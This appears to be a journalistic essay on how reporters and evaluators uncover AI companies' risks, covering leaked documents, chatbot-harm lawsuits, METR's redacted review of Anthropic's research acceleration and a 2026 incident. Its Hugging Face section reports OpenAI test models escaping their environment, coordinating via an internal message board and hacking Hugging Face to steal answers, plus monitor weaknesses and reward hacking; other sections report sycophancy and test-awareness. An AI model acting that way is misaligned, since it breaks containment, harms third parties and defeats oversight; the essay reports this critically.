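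### Papers that employees passed on

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Altman replied on Twitter that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. Within days Vox published company documents, including incorporation papers signed by Altman that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but the reporting no longer depended on former employees' memories.

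OpenAI then told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise. The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's dangers. In July *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Vox story contained nothing about whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. It probably helped other reporters mainly by making it possible for people who knew more to talk to them.

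Jeff Horwitz's reporting on Meta shows what a document can add to a test of the product. In April 2025 Horwitz, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, described hundreds of test conversations in which Meta's chatbots sometimes turned to sexual subjects with users who had identified themselves as minors. Meta dismissed the tests as contrived. The tests did not show whether anyone at the company had intended this, because a badly built product might behave the same way.

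By August, Horwitz was at Reuters and had obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages and allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document showed that staff had considered the question, but outsiders could not tell how often the chatbots had held such conversations, because only Meta had the logs.

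Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies before the end of the month. Meta promised to train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measured the effects of companion chatbots on children. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

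### Conversations that families kept

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint drew on months of his conversations with ChatGPT for its claims about what the chatbot had told him. It also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody had intervened.

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. In court it denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quoted selectively. It gave the judge fuller transcripts under seal. A reporter who read only the complaint would have seen only the excerpts one side chose, though they were the chatbot's actual words.

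In November 2025 *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that it had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Its reporters also interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Part of what OpenAI knew was already public. In April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote afterwards that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had gone ahead because other measures, including user trials, looked good.

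None of this shows how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that was some 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to follow comparable people who did and didn't use the chatbot, and OpenAI holds most of the data they would want.

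The first prominent suit of this kind has ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. A judge let most of the case go forward in May 2025. Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The suits probably helped bring about the restriction on minors, but because of the settlement, the public may never see the internal documents a trial would have produced.

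### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which its staff assess whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. One subject is how much AI speeds up the company's own research. If each model helps build the next, outsiders get less time to notice a problem. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's warning threshold was "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In August 2026 the company said it had not reached that threshold, but was less confident about this than before.

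METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

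"Less than two" was literally true, but nobody can measure research speed finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence in that report included a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse.

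METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, the same day as its review of the August report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews with staff and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

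The public part of the evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, so whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold may depend on whether the other causes count.

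#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it listed the kinds of evidence missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that.

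Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible for research methods, since a rival would like to know which ones work. It is harder to apply to the division of computing power, because a company could publish a rough percentage without explaining any method, though that might reveal something about its plans.

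METR's freedom to publish has varied from one job to the next.

| METR's work, 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October review of the risk report's section on misaligned models | The internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| November assessment of research speed | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |
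| Test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release | The model, plus some company information | Review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |

The terms for the first row come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They expected future terms to differ because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on independent evaluators. The terms for the last row come from METR (2026), whose summary went into the model's system card. The table suggests that a formal veto matters less than what an evaluator has seen. Anthropic could have suppressed the October review but made no substantive changes to it, while the November assessment, based on much closer access, lost most of its best evidence.

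METR took no payment for the November work except free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access later. Reporters who depend on executives face a similar risk, but few tell their readers.

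#### How the finding travelled

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, carried a summary line that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The line omitted that this applied only to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, and METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to open-ended work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. METR published no forecast, and the details of bottlenecks were removed, so readers can't judge whether his extrapolation is reasonable.

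Staff opinion would have been a poor substitute. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. A reporter with friendly sources at the company could easily have got the number and printed it.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended share-offering document that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic had its own internal data and was about to face investors, so it might have made the change anyway.

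### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July, and the incident is often cited as a company reporting on itself, although the order of events is more complicated.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
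|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees AI agents using an internal system as a message board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face detects and stops an intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that an autonomous AI agent carried it out |
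| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that includes the warnings from May and June |

The May and June entries, from *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), show that OpenAI's staff saw the first signs, but Hugging Face was the first to recognise a break-in, stop it and tell the public. OpenAI said its security team had also found the activity. By the time the two teams spoke, Hugging Face was already reconstructing what had happened.

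Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made silence much harder for OpenAI, since investigators were already looking for whoever ran the agent. Still, OpenAI identified itself within five days and later published embarrassing facts, admitting that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response and that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. Pressure played a part, as Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers and executives wanted OpenAI to publish its side.

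It is unclear whether the public would have learned of the escape if the models had attacked only OpenAI's own systems. They did break into some of those, and that came out in the August report. In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Hugging Face's notice seems to have led to disclosures that no reporter had obtained and that might otherwise have come much later, or not at all.

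Barry argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that expert assessments and security benchmarks had already given reason to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. A reporter who had read them could have asked each company how it kept its models contained during these tests and what had gone wrong so far. OpenAI would have had something to disclose from late May onward, though it might well have declined to answer.

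The consequences have been larger than in most of the other cases. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed a model. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards.

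### A resignation without new documents

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached far more people than METR's work. His post had more than 115 million views within two days. David Sacks complained that it contained no new evidence, and he was largely right. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. Coxon also described models that can detect when they are being tested, which companies had already written about.

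Mills's article presented Coxon as a whistleblower who had given up his shares. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and needed to stay six to receive any, so leaving early cost him money and removed one reason to flatter the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival. Readers needed to know this, although it is a weak reason to doubt him because he criticized both companies.

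*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, a personal guess that no one can check. The most useful new fact is Hubinger's statement that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to do so, because a reporter can compare it with the company's public documents and ask the chief executive whether he agrees.

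Coxon could have given reporters something to check without revealing trade secrets, such as an occasion when managers shortened a safety test. He may have had no such example, which would fit his account that Anthropic had not cut corners.

### Where reporters can look now

#### Court files

Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand the other's evidence, has already revealed facts that AI companies would have kept private. Court filings from January 2025, in a copyright suit by authors, showed Meta employees discussing the use of a library of pirated books. According to one message, staff got approval after raising the question with "MZ". In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The accusation may be unfair, but the public could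 not read it before the lawsuit.

Discovery covers only material relevant to a particular dispute, and judges often let companies file sensitive papers under seal. It also exposes people who sue to requests for private information. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of those who attended their son's memorial. States can obtain documents by subpoena, as Alabama is trying to do, but these usually stay private unless the state sues. Reporters can therefore learn more by requesting specific documents when a case ends or a judge unseals the file than by following the hearings.

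#### Share-offering documents

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a description of its business, finances and risks. Investors can sue if the filing contains a serious falsehood or leaves out something important, so lawyers check each sentence more carefully than anyone checks a chief executive's podcast interview. When CoreWeave went public in 2025, its filing showed that Microsoft had supplied 62% of its revenue the year before. Anthropic's November filing is valuable for the same reason, since its admission about the threshold appears in a document for which the company can be held liable.

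Companies use these filings to tell investors what might hurt the share price. They often mention lawsuits from users but rarely describe what happened to those users. They can also black out contract terms if publishing them would cause competitive harm. The easiest story usually comes from comparing drafts, because a company amends its filing several times and a new sentence about risk means something made the lawyers add it.

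#### Disclosure and whistleblower laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, the subject METR studied at Anthropic.

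Reporters can read much less of this than the state can. The law exempts incident reports and those summaries from California's public records act, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised summary each year. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A reporter can collect those descriptions from every company and compare them.

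The act also protects employees from retaliation, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only for what they tell the authorities or certain colleagues, not a newspaper. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, so he might not have qualified even if he had gone to the attorney general. Federal securities law offers more money, with the Securities and Exchange Commission paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. More AI staff may have something to report to the commission once their employers have made legally binding statements to investors.

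A protected report to a regulator doesn't reach the public by itself, though it can lead to a lawsuit whose file reporters can read.

#### The White House accord's auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that the deadline for both is 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

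Whether this helps reporters depends on the contracts. An auditor that is paid by the company and reports only to its board just gives the company another private opinion. Reporters should ask each company who its auditor is, who pays, and whether the auditor may publish its findings. The most important term is the right METR obtained to tell readers when the company has removed something and whether the conclusions depend on it. Without that right, readers can't tell whether a report has been censored.

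### Which risks outsiders can see

Outsiders have done best when someone other than the company had the evidence. Michigan's hospital had its patients' records, the Raines had their son's conversations, and Hugging Face had the traces of the intrusion on its own servers. Harm to users will usually leave this kind of evidence. One family's records can show that a harm happened, but often only the company knows how common it is.

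Outsiders can also find false claims about a released product, because anyone with an account can test it. They can establish managers' conduct too, but they need documents or several witnesses who agree. Vox and Reuters had company documents, and the *Times* had dozens of employees as witnesses. Coxon had an opinion and a good reputation, which were enough to start an argument but not to settle it.

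Unreleased models are harder for outsiders to investigate. Outsiders can estimate what the next models will be able to do, as Epoch AI's analysts did for hacking, but they can't see what a particular model has done in a laboratory unless it damages somebody else's property. METR had to spend eleven weeks inside Anthropic to discover that a published sentence was misleading, and it worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models. Readers have to take METR's word for much of the rest.

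A reporter without that access can still ask for facts that give away no research secrets. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment was the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. If every company published that date, outsiders could at least see how long a model had been used internally before the public heard of it. Reporters could also ask how many times a model has escaped a test environment in the past year. The question isn't hypothetical for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which have all admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing.
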